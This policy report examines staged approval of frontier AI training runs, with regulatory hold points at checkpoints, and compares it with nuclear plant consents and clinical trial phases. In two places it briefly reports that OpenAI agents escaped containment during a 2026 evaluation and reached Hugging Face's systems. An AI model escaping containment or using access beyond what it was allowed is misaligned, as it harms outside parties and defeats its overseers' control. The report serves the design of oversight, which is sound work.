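# Staged approval of frontier AI training runs: hold points at intermediate checkpoints

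## How a frontier training run proceeds and what a hold point would stop

Staged approval is a proposed way of regulating the training of frontier models, the most capable AI models. A developer would get permission to train a model only up to a defined point, where it would have to stop, save the model and let others test it in its partly trained state. Training could resume only after a reviewing body, a national or international authority with legal power over the run, had accepted the results. The idea borrows from nuclear construction and clinical trials, where work also waits for approval at set stages. No international body has this power over AI training today.

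### The stages of a run

A large language model is a network of numerical parameters, or weights, often numbering in the hundreds of billions. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, software measures the error in its predictions, and an algorithm called the optimizer changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that do this arithmetic, repeat the step for weeks or months.

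Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous, varied body of text. It gains most of its general knowledge at this stage.

Mid-training comes next. The term has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than the former and longer than the latter. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use this phase to train the model on better and more specialised data, such as code and mathematics, and to lengthen the text it can handle at once. They also lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model, until it is close to zero. *ReMiT* (2026) describes mid-training as a natural time to build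 up reasoning ability. A test at the end of pretraining would come before any such gains, and a licence that refers to "mid-training" has to define the term.

Post-training turns a text predictor into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 accelerators. Pretraining, including mid-training and the long-text stage, took about 47 of those days, leaving about nine for the rest. Frontier developers may well divide their time differently, since they can put far more into reinforcement learning.

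The next stages are internal use, when the developer's own staff use and test the model, and release, when outside users get access. Internal use carries its own risks. OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 its agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This and similar incidents that year happened during testing, before the systems reached customers, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* A review just before release would therefore have come too late to prevent them. The incidents are weaker evidence for a hold halfway through pretraining, because the failure was in how capable agents were handled during testing.

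### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Developers save them often because hardware fails often. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training with 466 interruptions (more than eight a day), 419 of them unexpected. After each interruption, the run had to resume from a checkpoint. Stopping and resuming is therefore routine, but a hold point would change how long the stop lasts and who decides when it ends.

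To resume properly, a developer needs more than the weights. Most large runs use an optimizer of the Adam family, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (the directions and sizes of the corrections) and one of their squares. It uses both to decide how far to move the weight next. Training also commonly keeps a high-precision master copy of the weights beside the 16-bit copy that does the fast arithmetic. By Han and colleagues' count the sizes come out as follows, worked here for a model of one trillion parameters:

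| Item | Bytes per parameter | One trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| Master weights, 32-bit | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 8 terabytes |
| Total | 14 | 14 terabytes |

Including the 16-bit gradients, which the system holds in memory but need not save, brings the total to 16 bytes per parameter. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives a similar figure, reporting that a checkpoint takes up at least seven times the space of the 16-bit model, or at least 14 bytes per parameter. It also warns that omitting the optimizer's values can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training restarts.

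An exact restart requires the whole training state, which consists of the 14 terabytes, the random seeds, the code and the position in the data. Without the position, the model will see some text twice and miss other text.

A regulator's approval has to cover the whole training state, not just the weights, because otherwise nobody can say that the run that resumed is the run that passed. But the 2 terabytes of weights are enough to use the model, and to train it further with a fresh optimizer and a rougher start. Locking up the full state would therefore prevent little if a copy of the weights still circulated inside the company.

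The hold also cannot be tied to a particular set of machines. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes checkpoints that record each piece by its place in the model, regardless of hardware layout, so that a run can resume on a differently arranged cluster. Switching off one data centre does not by itself prevent such a run from continuing elsewhere.

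### An invented run for the arithmetic

Frontier developers rarely publish full accounts of their training runs, so the rest of this report uses an invented example. The run uses 100,000 accelerators for 90 days. Each accelerator performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for an assumed $2.50 per hour.

- Compute: 100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations
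- Cost per day: 100,000 × 24 hours × 2.50 dollars = 6 million dollars
- Cost of the run: 6 million dollars × 90 = 540 million dollars

The assumed speed is reasonable for an older chip and low for a new one. Olmo 3's main pretraining phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.06 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The phase ran for 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024, so each chip averaged about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, including any downtime. Tao and colleagues measured 8.58 × 10^14 per chip on the newer B300 while training a model of 1.2 trillion parameters. At that speed the example run would take 42 days, but they used at most 512 chips, and a cluster two hundred times larger would probably not sustain the same rate per chip.

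The price is the less certain number. *Olmo 3* uses 2 dollars per H100-hour, a 2025 figure for a chip that is no longer the newest. At that rate, the example run costs 4.8 million dollars a day and 432 million in total, and each extra dollar per hour adds 2.4 million a day. A chip that is twice as fast will probably rent for more, so errors in speed and price partly cancel in the total cost, but not in the daily cost. The 540 million dollars covers only accelerator time for the run itself, not staff, data or earlier experiments.

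### Hold points and witness points

A hold point is a defined stage that training may not pass until a named authority agrees. The authority clears the hold point by giving that agreement. At a witness point, the authority may observe or test while training continues.

At a hold point, the accelerators wait until the authority responds, whereas at a witness point the run proceeds even if the authority does nothing. An understaffed authority therefore causes delays at hold points and misses inspections at witness points.

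Existing practice is closer to a witness point, except that the company does the checking itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' published policies, several of which provide for testing during training. Microsoft's policy calls for one assessment during pretraining, another once pretraining is complete and another before deployment. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR also excerpts, calls for lighter evaluations at "appropriate trigger points", which a developer may define by measures such as time, training compute or stage of development. A hold point could use the same markers, though it is disputed which work best, and training would stop there until someone outside the company has decided whether it may continue.

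### One staged approval, step by step

Suppose the licence for the example run sets its first hold point at an illustrative 10^26 operations. The cluster does about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so it reaches the hold point on day 29, after about $174 million of accelerator time.

The process starts before training, with an application. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a developer could disclose at this stage, including the expected dates and compute, a description of the data, the location of the cluster, the security measures, the expected capability, how the developer will watch for surprises, who will evaluate the model and how many weeks the evaluators will have. Belfield wrote the list for information-sharing and does not propose a licence, but it would serve as an application form almost unchanged.

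Belfield also points out that reviewers can check the entries against one another. If a developer declares the example run's cluster and dates but only 10^26 operations, two thirds of the capacity is unaccounted for, and the reviewing body can ask why. The obvious objection is that rivals can learn about costs and launches from the dates and compute. Belfield proposes weighing that commercial harm against the public benefit and, where necessary, giving the full details only to trusted parties such as the home government. In response to concerns about paperwork, he argues that companies already hold all of this information.

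The reviewing body then authorises training only up to checkpoint 1. Before that checkpoint, it may use witness points to look at logs or early test scores.

On day 29 the developer stops the run, saves the training state and seals it. Sealing could mean computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the files, and giving the hash to the reviewing body. Encryption also helps by protecting the files from thieves. An earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces Amazon's policy, which states that the company already encrypts intermediate checkpoints and limits who can open them. But a developer that holds the keys can still continue training, and a hash can show that the sealed copy is intact but not that no other copy is in use.

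Evaluators next test a copy of the checkpoint. A raw checkpoint from the middle of pretraining follows instructions poorly, so they may have to train the copy a little before they can measure its capabilities. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes requires at least basic fine-tuning for instruction-following and tool use before such tests. A flat ban on training during a hold would block the tests the hold is meant to allow. The licence has to permit test copies and specify what happens to them afterwards.

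The reviewing body can then decide in four ways:

- **Continue.** The developer trains on to the next hold point.
- **Continue with conditions.** The body might demand tighter security for the weights, an extra witness point, or limits on internal use. There is a private precedent in the policy of G42, an AI company, under which development must pause if the company cannot reach the necessary level of security.
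- **Roll back.** The developer returns to an earlier checkpoint and trains again from there, with different data or methods. It loses the compute spent in between.
- **Stop.** The run ends, and the body has to say what may happen to the checkpoints that remain.

If the reviewing body allows the run to continue, the developer reloads the sealed state, shows that its hash matches the one on file, and restarts with the same code at the same place in the data. The developer should include any change it wants to make, such as a different data mix, in its request for clearance, because the reviewing body can only approve what it knows about.

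A hold stops only the updating of one training state. Unless the licence says more, staff may still use checkpoint 1 for their own work, and the developer may use the 100,000 accelerators to train another model, which would avoid paying for idle machines. Whether a hold improves safety therefore depends a good deal on what else the licence restricts. If the concern is a model that could do damage from inside the company, as in the July incident, stopping further training while allowing internal use leaves most of the danger in place.

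### What exists in 2026

The main international text on risk during training is still the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The companies promise to assess risks across a model's life, including "before and during training", though only "as appropriate" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archived by AGORA). They also promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from governments, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold.

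METR found that by December 2025, eight of the twelve published policies contained conditions for halting development. Signatories to the European Code of Practice commit to proceed with development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, so the developer makes that judgment under the Code, as it does under the published policies.

Governments have since gone somewhat further on paper. On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, met in Paris to sign the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". Any hold point needs a working off-switch, but the declaration leaves control of it to the developer and creates no body to approve runs. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international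 declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that enforcement remains unclear.

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Over 30 countries backed a more tentative joint declaration, led by Finland and Norway, at that month's UN General Assembly. According to *Look to the Skies*, the declaration asked them to build on existing mechanisms while exploring whether a new AI institution is needed.

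## Hold points in nuclear construction and stage gates in clinical trials

Nuclear and drug regulators have decades of experience with staged approval, but their methods differ. The British nuclear regulator can place a hold at almost any point in a reactor's construction. The American regulator relies on a decisive hold near the end, and judges the plant by criteria fixed in the licence at the start. Drug regulators limit how many people receive a new drug at each stage.

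### Consent by stages at Hinkley Point C

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. Every licence carries 36 standard conditions, set out in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Condition 19 requires the licence holder to divide construction into stages "where appropriate". Where ONR specifies, the licence holder needs ONR's consent to begin construction or to move from one stage to the next. It must also produce documents justifying the safety of the planned construction. Condition 21 applies the same rule to commissioning, the testing that brings a newly built plant into operation.

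ONR can also order a halt to construction at any time, and work may then restart only with its consent. Condition 20 extends the staged system to design changes made during construction. ONR may later revise or withdraw a consent it has given.

The company draws up the hold points, and ONR chooses which to control and how firmly. According to ONR's *LC19*, a guide for inspectors, ONR may require its permission for every stage or only for some. It mostly uses "derived powers", which come from the company's own procedures, and keeps formal consent for a few stages.

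Hold points at Hinkley Point C, a plant with two reactors under construction in Somerset, vary in formality. The first construction consent, in March 2017, covered only the first structural concrete, and more hold points were to follow up to the start of operation (ONR, 2017). The concrete for unit 1's nuclear island, the buildings around the reactor, also needed formal consent, and ONR assessed that request in November 2018 (ONR, 2018). For the pumping station, which supplies sea water for cooling, the company needed only ONR's "agreement". By 2022 the project was ready to fit pipes and cables, and ONR published 36 pages of reasons for allowing this to begin, according to NucNet's *Regulator gives go-ahead for next phase of work at Hinkley Point C* (2022).

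ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025) describes one of these holds in unusual detail. The hold applied to the unit 1 reactor pressure vessel, the steel container of almost 500 tonnes that will hold the core. In July 2023, ONR specified that the company, NNB GenCo, would need consent before moving the vessel out of its store on the site. The company's own hold point panel had already begun to list what the company would have to prove. The final list had 26 expectations, ranging from the safety case to the lifting gear.

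The evidence then went through three internal reviews. The panel examined it at two meetings in July and August 2024. The company's "internal nuclear regulator" reviewed it separately and added three actions. The nuclear safety committee, which the licence requires to have at least one independent member present, considered it in September. NNB GenCo applied to ONR in October 2024 and had consent by December, according to ONR's *Major permissioning milestone reached at Hinkley Point C* (2024).

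About 15 months passed between ONR's specification and the company's request, but only weeks between the request and the decision. ONR could decide quickly because it had followed the work throughout. Its staff had observed a panel meeting and the committee meeting, inspected the crane, and assessed the vessel's structure before it left the factory in France.

ONR gave its approval while a lot of work was still unfinished. Six of the 20 points left over from the factory remained open, and ONR's specialists accepted that these could wait until a later round of testing. Of the 64 findings from the original design assessment that were due by this stage, ONR had agreed to postpone 15. Twelve of the company's own actions were open on the day it applied, with four weeks to close them before the lift. Much of the work at this hold point was deciding which unfinished items had to be closed before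 the next step and which could wait. A reviewing body for AI should probably expect its usual decision to be "continue with conditions" too.

ONR placed a hold here because it was concerned about the vessel itself. Moving the vessel carries ordinary industrial risks, such as dropping it or injuring someone, but ONR wrote that these alone would probably not have justified formal consent. The French factory had had quality problems, and a Japanese supplier of forgings had kept irregular manufacturing records. Nobody can show that a failure of the vessel would be tolerable, so the safety case depends on the vessel not failing. ONR wanted a formal decision partly so that it could publish the grounds for its confidence. It used a convenient point in the schedule to settle questions about work done years earlier in other countries.

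ONR approved unit 2's vessel much faster. In June 2026 it allowed installation after a single readiness inspection, without a formal consent, because the company had handled unit 1 well (ONR, *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation*, 2026).

Hinkley Point C is nevertheless very late. Construction Management's *Hinkley Point C hit by delay and cost hike* reports that EDF, the parent company, now expects the first reactor to start in 2030 and blames the latest 12-month slip on electromechanical work. That explanation does not involve ONR's consents, but assembling evidence for 26 expectations does take staff and time, which outsiders cannot easily separate from the rest of the project's schedule.

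### Criteria fixed in advance at Vogtle

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to license reactors in two steps, first with a permit to build and later with a licence to operate. A company could therefore finish a plant and then wait for permission to run it. Part 52 of the NRC's regulations offers a combined licence for both steps. This licence specifies at the start the inspections, tests and analyses the company must perform and the acceptance criteria the plant must meet.

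By law, these criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the plant has been built and will run in conformity with its licence. The company does the tests and notifies the NRC as it completes each item. NRC staff review every notice and inspect a sample of the work. The company may load fuel only after the NRC has formally found that the plant meets all the criteria. *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022), the NRC's notice of its first such finding, sets out this legal basis. In hold-point terms, Part 52 provides a long series of witness points followed by one hold point before fuel loading.

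Vogtle units 3 and 4, in Georgia, were the first reactors to go through the whole process. Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024), in *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, the NRC's own review of the project, give the dates:

| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined licence | 10 February 2012 | 10 February 2012 |
| Company reports all criteria complete | 29 July 2022 | 20 July 2023 |
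| NRC finds the criteria met | 3 August 2022 | 28 July 2023 |
| Wait for the decision | 5 days | 8 days |

A wait of about a week after more than ten years of building is remarkably short for a regulator, and Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC caused no unnecessary delay. But the NRC was judging its own performance. The week also starts on the day the company declared everything complete, so it excludes the time the company needed before it could make that declaration.

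In February 2022 Southern Company, whose subsidiaries were building the Vogtle plant, announced a further delay of three to six months. Its chief executive said it had found "incomplete and missing inspection records" for much of the material and equipment in unit 3, World Nuclear News reported in *Further delay in startup of Vogtle AP1000s*. The company needed those records before it could load fuel and had tens of thousands to work through, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Southern took a $920 million charge on the project for the last quarter of 2021, though it blamed the records for only part of the delay. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution later reported that a state-appointed monitor estimated the backlog had added several months and about $500 million to the project.

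The immediate cause of that delay was that the builder had not kept its records up to date. The approval process also contributed in one sense, because a builder with no duty to prove what it had built could have carried on. Some of the construction problems were real, too. The NRC had to carry out a supplemental inspection of unit 3 after two "White" findings, a grade above its lowest, to check whether the company understood their causes. I think the fairest explanation for the delay is that the company left the evidence for its work until the end.

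The criteria themselves also caused problems. One required a protective coating to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. A batch came out at 99.88, and the company had to write an analysis to justify using it. Another required nitrogen in a flow test. Compressed air would have worked just as well and was available sooner, but the company needed a licence amendment to use it. A third required an "as-built" inspection of cables that could not be installed until after fuel loading, so it could not be met in time. Several criteria referred to "pre-operational" conditions without defining them, and the company and the NRC argued over what the phrase meant.

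By August 2023 the NRC had processed 195 requests to amend the licences. Each took 223 days on average from request to approval, according to *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation by Roberts, the manager who handled these criteria for the company. The quickest, which removed the impossible cable inspection, took 52 days. The company also cut the criteria for unit 3 from 875 to 398 by merging some and deleting others. This saved paperwork, but Nist and Lopez-Santiago point out that the merged criteria became so large that some could not be closed until the end of construction.

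As in Somerset, the second reactor was easier. NRC inspectors spent 29 percent more hours than planned checking unit 3 against its criteria and 32 percent fewer on unit 4. These figures cover only two reactors at one site. The only other project in the NRC's review, two units at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, stopped in 2017 when its owner abandoned construction.

### Few people before many: clinical trials

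Drug regulation works on a similar principle, which *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. Needing approval makes the company test more carefully than it otherwise would.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, describes three phases of trials before a drug goes on sale. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and must show how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 involves no more than several hundred patients with the disease, and tests whether the drug works and which short-term harms are common. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people, enough to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks and to write a label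 for doctors.

Before the first US trial, the company must send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing data and trial plan, then wait 30 days. If the FDA has not objected by then, the trial may start. The company can begin later trials under the same application once it has sent each plan to the FDA and an ethics board has approved it, although the FDA can still impose a clinical hold. Companies usually meet with the FDA before phase 3, but no general rule requires the FDA's formal consent between phases.

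In the United States, a drug does not strictly need the regulator's approval after every trial phase, although many people think it does. At the first hold, the trial can go ahead if the FDA does not respond within 30 days, whereas the reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C must stay in its store until the regulator gives permission. The FDA's strongest veto comes at the end, when the company applies to sell the drug.

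During a large trial, a data monitoring committee often reviews the results as they come in. Its members are clinicians and statisticians independent of the company, and they can see which patients are getting the drug, while the company and the treating doctors usually cannot. They meet at planned intervals and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The company makes the decision, but it would need a very good reason to ignore a recommendation to stop. The FDA requires a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent, and advises companies on when to use one in other trials.

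Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of gatekeeping lies in the experiments that come before the regulator's decision. Vogtle fits this well, since the evidence took months and the finding took five days.

Stages can also fail if they come too close together. In March 2006, at a London hospital, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease, in its first human trial. Two others received a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had done monkeys no visible harm. Staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, so the last man received his little more than an hour after the first. Within about 90 minutes of their infusions, the six men given the drug began to fall ill with a violent immune reaction, and all of them needed intensive care for failing organs. All survived.

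The British regulator had approved the trial plan. Staff dosed the men one after another, but at intervals shorter than the drug took to show its effect, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others. A British government expert group recommended that staff in such trials give a new drug to one person first and watch that person for long enough before treating the next. The European Medicines Agency adopted staggered dosing in its guidance the following year and extended it in 2017.

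The same mistake is easy to make with an AI model. If the developer may give a checkpoint to a thousand employees after three days, but evaluators need three weeks to find out what it can do, the stages don't ensure that the checkpoint is evaluated before people use it.

### The arithmetic of repeated looks

Trial statisticians worked out long ago, using only a little mathematics, that checking results repeatedly creates more chances to be misled by them.

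Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo in five equal batches of patients, and the drug does nothing. Call the differences between the two groups X₁ to X₅, scaled so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After k batches, the statistician calculates

Z_k = (X₁ + … + X_k) / √k

and declares an effect if Z_k is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With a useless drug, this happens 5 percent of the time in a single test. If the statistician tests after every batch and stops at the first positive result, the false-alarm rate is the chance that at least one of the five values crosses the line.

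Each look includes all the earlier patients, so the values tend to move together. The correlation between looks j and k (with j the earlier) is √(j/k), which is 0.71 for the first and second looks and 0.89 for the fourth and fifth. Peter Armitage and colleagues showed in 1969 that the overall false positive rate for five looks is about 14 percent. That is lower than the roughly 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵) that five independent tests would give, but nearly three times the 5 percent the statistician meant to accept.

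In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a remedy that trials still use widely. For five looks, Z_k must pass 2.04 × √(5/k) in either direction:

| Look | False alarms so far, using 1.96 every time | O'Brien-Fleming threshold for Z | Chance of passing it at that look alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
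| 5 | 14.2% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Under this rule the false-alarm rate over all five looks is 5 percent. Multiplying the threshold at look k by √k gives the same number each time, so the trial stops when the running total, X₁ + … + X_k, passes 4.56. After one batch the total has a standard deviation of 1, so passing 4.56 would take an extraordinary result. After five batches the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24, and 4.56 is only about two standard deviations. Stopping at the first look therefore takes an average difference per batch five times as large as stopping at the last. The final threshold is barely above 1.96, so a trial that runs its full course loses very little by allowing early looks.

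A training run with five hold points would face the same problem. If a test wrongly flags a safe checkpoint 5 percent of the time and uses fresh questions at each hold, it would flag 23 percent of safe runs at least once. With ten such tests at each hold, a safe run would get 2.5 false flags on average, and if the tests were independent, 92 percent of safe runs would get at least one. Real tests overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a rule that stops a run on any single flag would still stop most runs.

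Retesting can cause the opposite error, passing a dangerous checkpoint. Suppose a test does this 5 percent of the time, and the developer may try again with new questions whenever the model fails. Over up to five attempts, the chance of a wrong pass is also 23 percent. The licence therefore has to set the number of attempts in advance and require that failed ones stay on the record.

Copying the O'Brien-Fleming thresholds would be a mistake, however. They are strict early on because a trial that stops too soon may put a useless drug on the market. Applied to dangerous capabilities, they would require overwhelming evidence to stop a run at the first hold and only ordinary evidence at the last. Even trial committees often accept weaker evidence for stopping when it points to harm. More fundamentally, a model changes between checkpoints, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial, so each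 batch of patients adds to the evidence about it. A reviewing body therefore cannot simply add the scores from checkpoint 1 to those from checkpoint 2, and the 14 percent figure, which depends on adding them, does not apply either.

### How far the comparison holds for a training run

Criteria set in advance carry over only partly to training runs. Most of the criteria at Vogtle came from a certified reactor design, so the tests checked whether the builder had produced the plant that the design described. The developer of a training run can specify the data, the code, the amount of compute and the security around the weights, and a reviewing body can check each of these against the application, much as the NRC checked a coating. But the plans don't specify what the model will be able to do. Criteria for capabilities therefore have to set out what happens if a given result appears, before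 anyone knows whether it will.

Vogtle also shows how to write the criteria that can be fixed in advance. A first hold at 10^26 operations needs a tolerance, or the developer will have to explain an overshoot of a tenth of a percent. A test should specify the result that matters and leave out details that don't, such as nitrogen. Bad criteria also need a quick way to be corrected, because the quickest amendment at Vogtle took 52 days and the average one 223, while the whole example run lasts 90. ONR and NNB GenCo spent 15 months between specification and request, five times the length of the example run, so nearly all of the argument over what counts as a pass would have to take place before training starts.

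The separation of builder and judge depends least on the technology. ONR examines the company's evidence rather than redoing its work, sends inspectors to the site and makes a decision that the company cannot make for itself. The NRC works in much the same way, and stations some of its inspectors at the site. Nothing about neural networks rules out this arrangement, but it needs a regulator that can see what the company is doing. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that give drug regulators this view. The product is identifiable because it is a molecule registered with the FDA. Drugs are hard to develop or sell in secret because insurers, doctors and hospitals are involved. Researchers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have established ways of measuring it. Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI fits these conditions badly. They doubt that anyone can define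 the product cleanly, and they describe some of the harms as too uncertain to be given a probability.

Their objection that the product is unclear seems weaker for a hold during training than for a review of finished systems, because a sealed training state is a definite object with a hash, even if the many products later derived from it are not. The objection about unknown harms is at least as strong halfway through a run as at the end, and hold points do not address it.

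The practice of deciding beforehand when to test, what to test for and how many tries to allow carries over to training runs. But repeated inspections take less effort with practice in nuclear construction because the second reactor copies the first. ONR could approve unit 2's vessel after one inspection because it had already watched the company install an identical one. The next frontier model is usually larger than the last, with different data and training methods, so a clean record justifies more trust in the developer's procedures than in the new model.

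Clinical trials limit harm by exposing a few people before many, but pretraining has almost no such protection. If a phase 1 trial goes badly, only the people who took the drug are harmed. Harm from a training run can spread further, because thieves can copy the weights and an agent under test can reach systems whose owners took no part in the test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The nearest equivalent to staggered dosing would be staged internal use, in which developers run a few copies of the model in a closed environment and wait long enough for problems to appear before giving anyone wider access.

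Reactors also have a clear point at which the danger begins. A defect in the plant cannot release radiation until the company loads fuel, so the NRC could put its one decisive hold there. Roberts argues that because defects were harmless before then, the NRC was too strict about faults the company would have fixed anyway. Nobody can yet identify the moment when a training run becomes dangerous. A capability may build up gradually, or become apparent only after post-training, and by then the developer may have been using the model for weeks.

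## The case for approval by a public body at each stage of training

If nobody can tell in advance when a training run will become dangerous, one answer is to check it several times and let a public body decide whether it may continue. The most detailed plan of this kind, *Certified Safe* (2024), adapts the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on tests, the manufacturer carries them out on prototypes, and the FAA approves the design once the results show that it meets the rules. Under *Certified Safe*, a hypothetical agency called the Federal AI Administration would use a similar process for AI models in the United States.

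### Forecasts, tolerance ranges and forced pauses

The process would apply to any model whose developer plans to use more than 10^26 operations to train it, which includes the example run. The agency would set up a Board of independent machine-learning experts and its own senior inspectors, and the developer would need a Training Authorization before starting. The application would have to describe the model, the data and the security, and forecast the model's scores at various checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each forecast and evidence for the numbers.

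Much of that evidence would come from scaling laws, formulas that use the results of earlier training runs to predict a model's average error from its compute and data. The developer can then estimate test scores from the predicted error, although *Certified Safe* concedes that this method may miss abilities that appear suddenly. The protection a run needs depends on these forecasts, so a developer that expects a very capable model must have stronger security in place from the first day, with a margin for abilities somewhat beyond the forecast.

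During training, the developer tests the checkpoints and compares the results with its forecasts. Suppose the developer of the example run has forecast a score of 40 percent on a hacking test at day 30, give or take 5 points, and 60 percent at day 90. A score of 43 at day 30 requires no changes, but if the score is 58, the developer must revise its later forecasts. If the new forecast for day 90 is much higher, the developer must strengthen its safety and security measures. The Board may also pause the run if it would probably not have authorised training based on the new forecast.

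*Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that already matches the state of the art a third of the way through training and still has a lot of improvement ahead. In the example run, that would be day 30, with $180 million spent and $360 million still to be spent.

The developer does not have to explain a surprising result, and may not be able to. It can regain the Board's confidence by getting its revised forecasts right or by showing that the new abilities are no great cause for concern. This leniency is sensible, because a developer that files dozens of forecasts will miss a few by chance.

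Developers would also have a reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too high means paying for security they do not need and forecasting too low risks a pause. Ten idle days would cost $60 million in the example run, so many developers would probably err on the high side, which is the safer mistake. The tolerance ranges are a bigger weakness, because every developer would want wide ones. *Certified Safe* allows wide ranges for particularly novel models, so the check is loosest on the models the Board knows least about, although the paper calls for developers to adjust the ranges as training proceeds.

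While the run continues, the agency and the developer also write the requirements that the finished model must meet and plan the tests for them, which saves time later. After training, the agency gets full access to the model, repeats a sample of the developer's tests and decides whether the developer may deploy it.

This plan requires approval before training and before deployment. Between those approvals, training continues unless the Board intervenes, so most checkpoints are witness points backed by a capability-triggered hold. Turning one or two of them into true hold points would be a small change to the written plan. The forecasts would also help at these hold points, because the Board would already have an agreed record of what it expected to see.

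### Three other designs

Shahar Avin's *AI Regulation*, an undated flowchart for domestic law, would make it a crime to train a model in the highest risk category and would require permission, such as a licence from a national regulator, to train a high-risk one. A developer with permission would first train a "minimal viable model" and submit it to outside evaluators. If the model showed unexpected risky behavior, the developer would have to stop, tell the regulator, publish a warning for other researchers and fund research into the problem. Otherwise it would train larger models step by step, sending checkpoints to the evaluators and logging them with the regulator, and would have to stop if unexpected risks appeared.

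Mistakes cost less on a small model. A pilot with 1 percent of the example run's compute would take less than a day on the full cluster and cost $5.4 million. But the pilot is useful only if dangerous behavior shows up at small scale, and Avin lists dangerous behavior that appears only at larger scale among the threats his design leaves unresolved.

Another design uses two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, government or international inspectors must oversee the run as it happens, and they may pause it whenever the model seems too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer can appeal. Above the higher threshold, training is illegal unless an expert board and the participating countries agree to an exception. A fixed share of the run's compute goes to testing, so the developer cannot cut back the tests when money or time runs short. For the example run, a 2 percent share would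 be 1.8 days of the whole cluster, or $10.8 million.

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* puts all developers on the same annual schedule. They register their plans in advance, including expected behavior and criteria for halting the run. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run. It treats all models that arrive by 30 June as if they had arrived together, spends six months evaluating them, and on 31 December approves the successful ones for sale. If no model passes, the limit stays the same.

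This removes much of the reward for rushing, since a company that finishes in February gains little over one that finishes in June. It would also let companies point out dangers in their rivals' models, which they have the skill and motive to find. But the plan does not directly regulate dangerous behavior during training, as *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* acknowledges. It also depends on tests built on one generation of models working on the next. And a company that finishes in February could use its model internally for ten months before the regulator decides, unless the rules forbid it.

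| Design | Who tests | What happens at a checkpoint if nobody objects | What can stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and a Board | Developer; agency can check | Training continues | Board's decision |
| Small model first | Outside evaluators | Larger models follow the small one; training then continues | Duty to stop if unexpected risks appear |
| Two compute thresholds | Public inspectors | Training continues | Inspectors' decision |
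| One calendar | Regulator, with help from rivals | No public review until the run ends | Developer's registered criteria |

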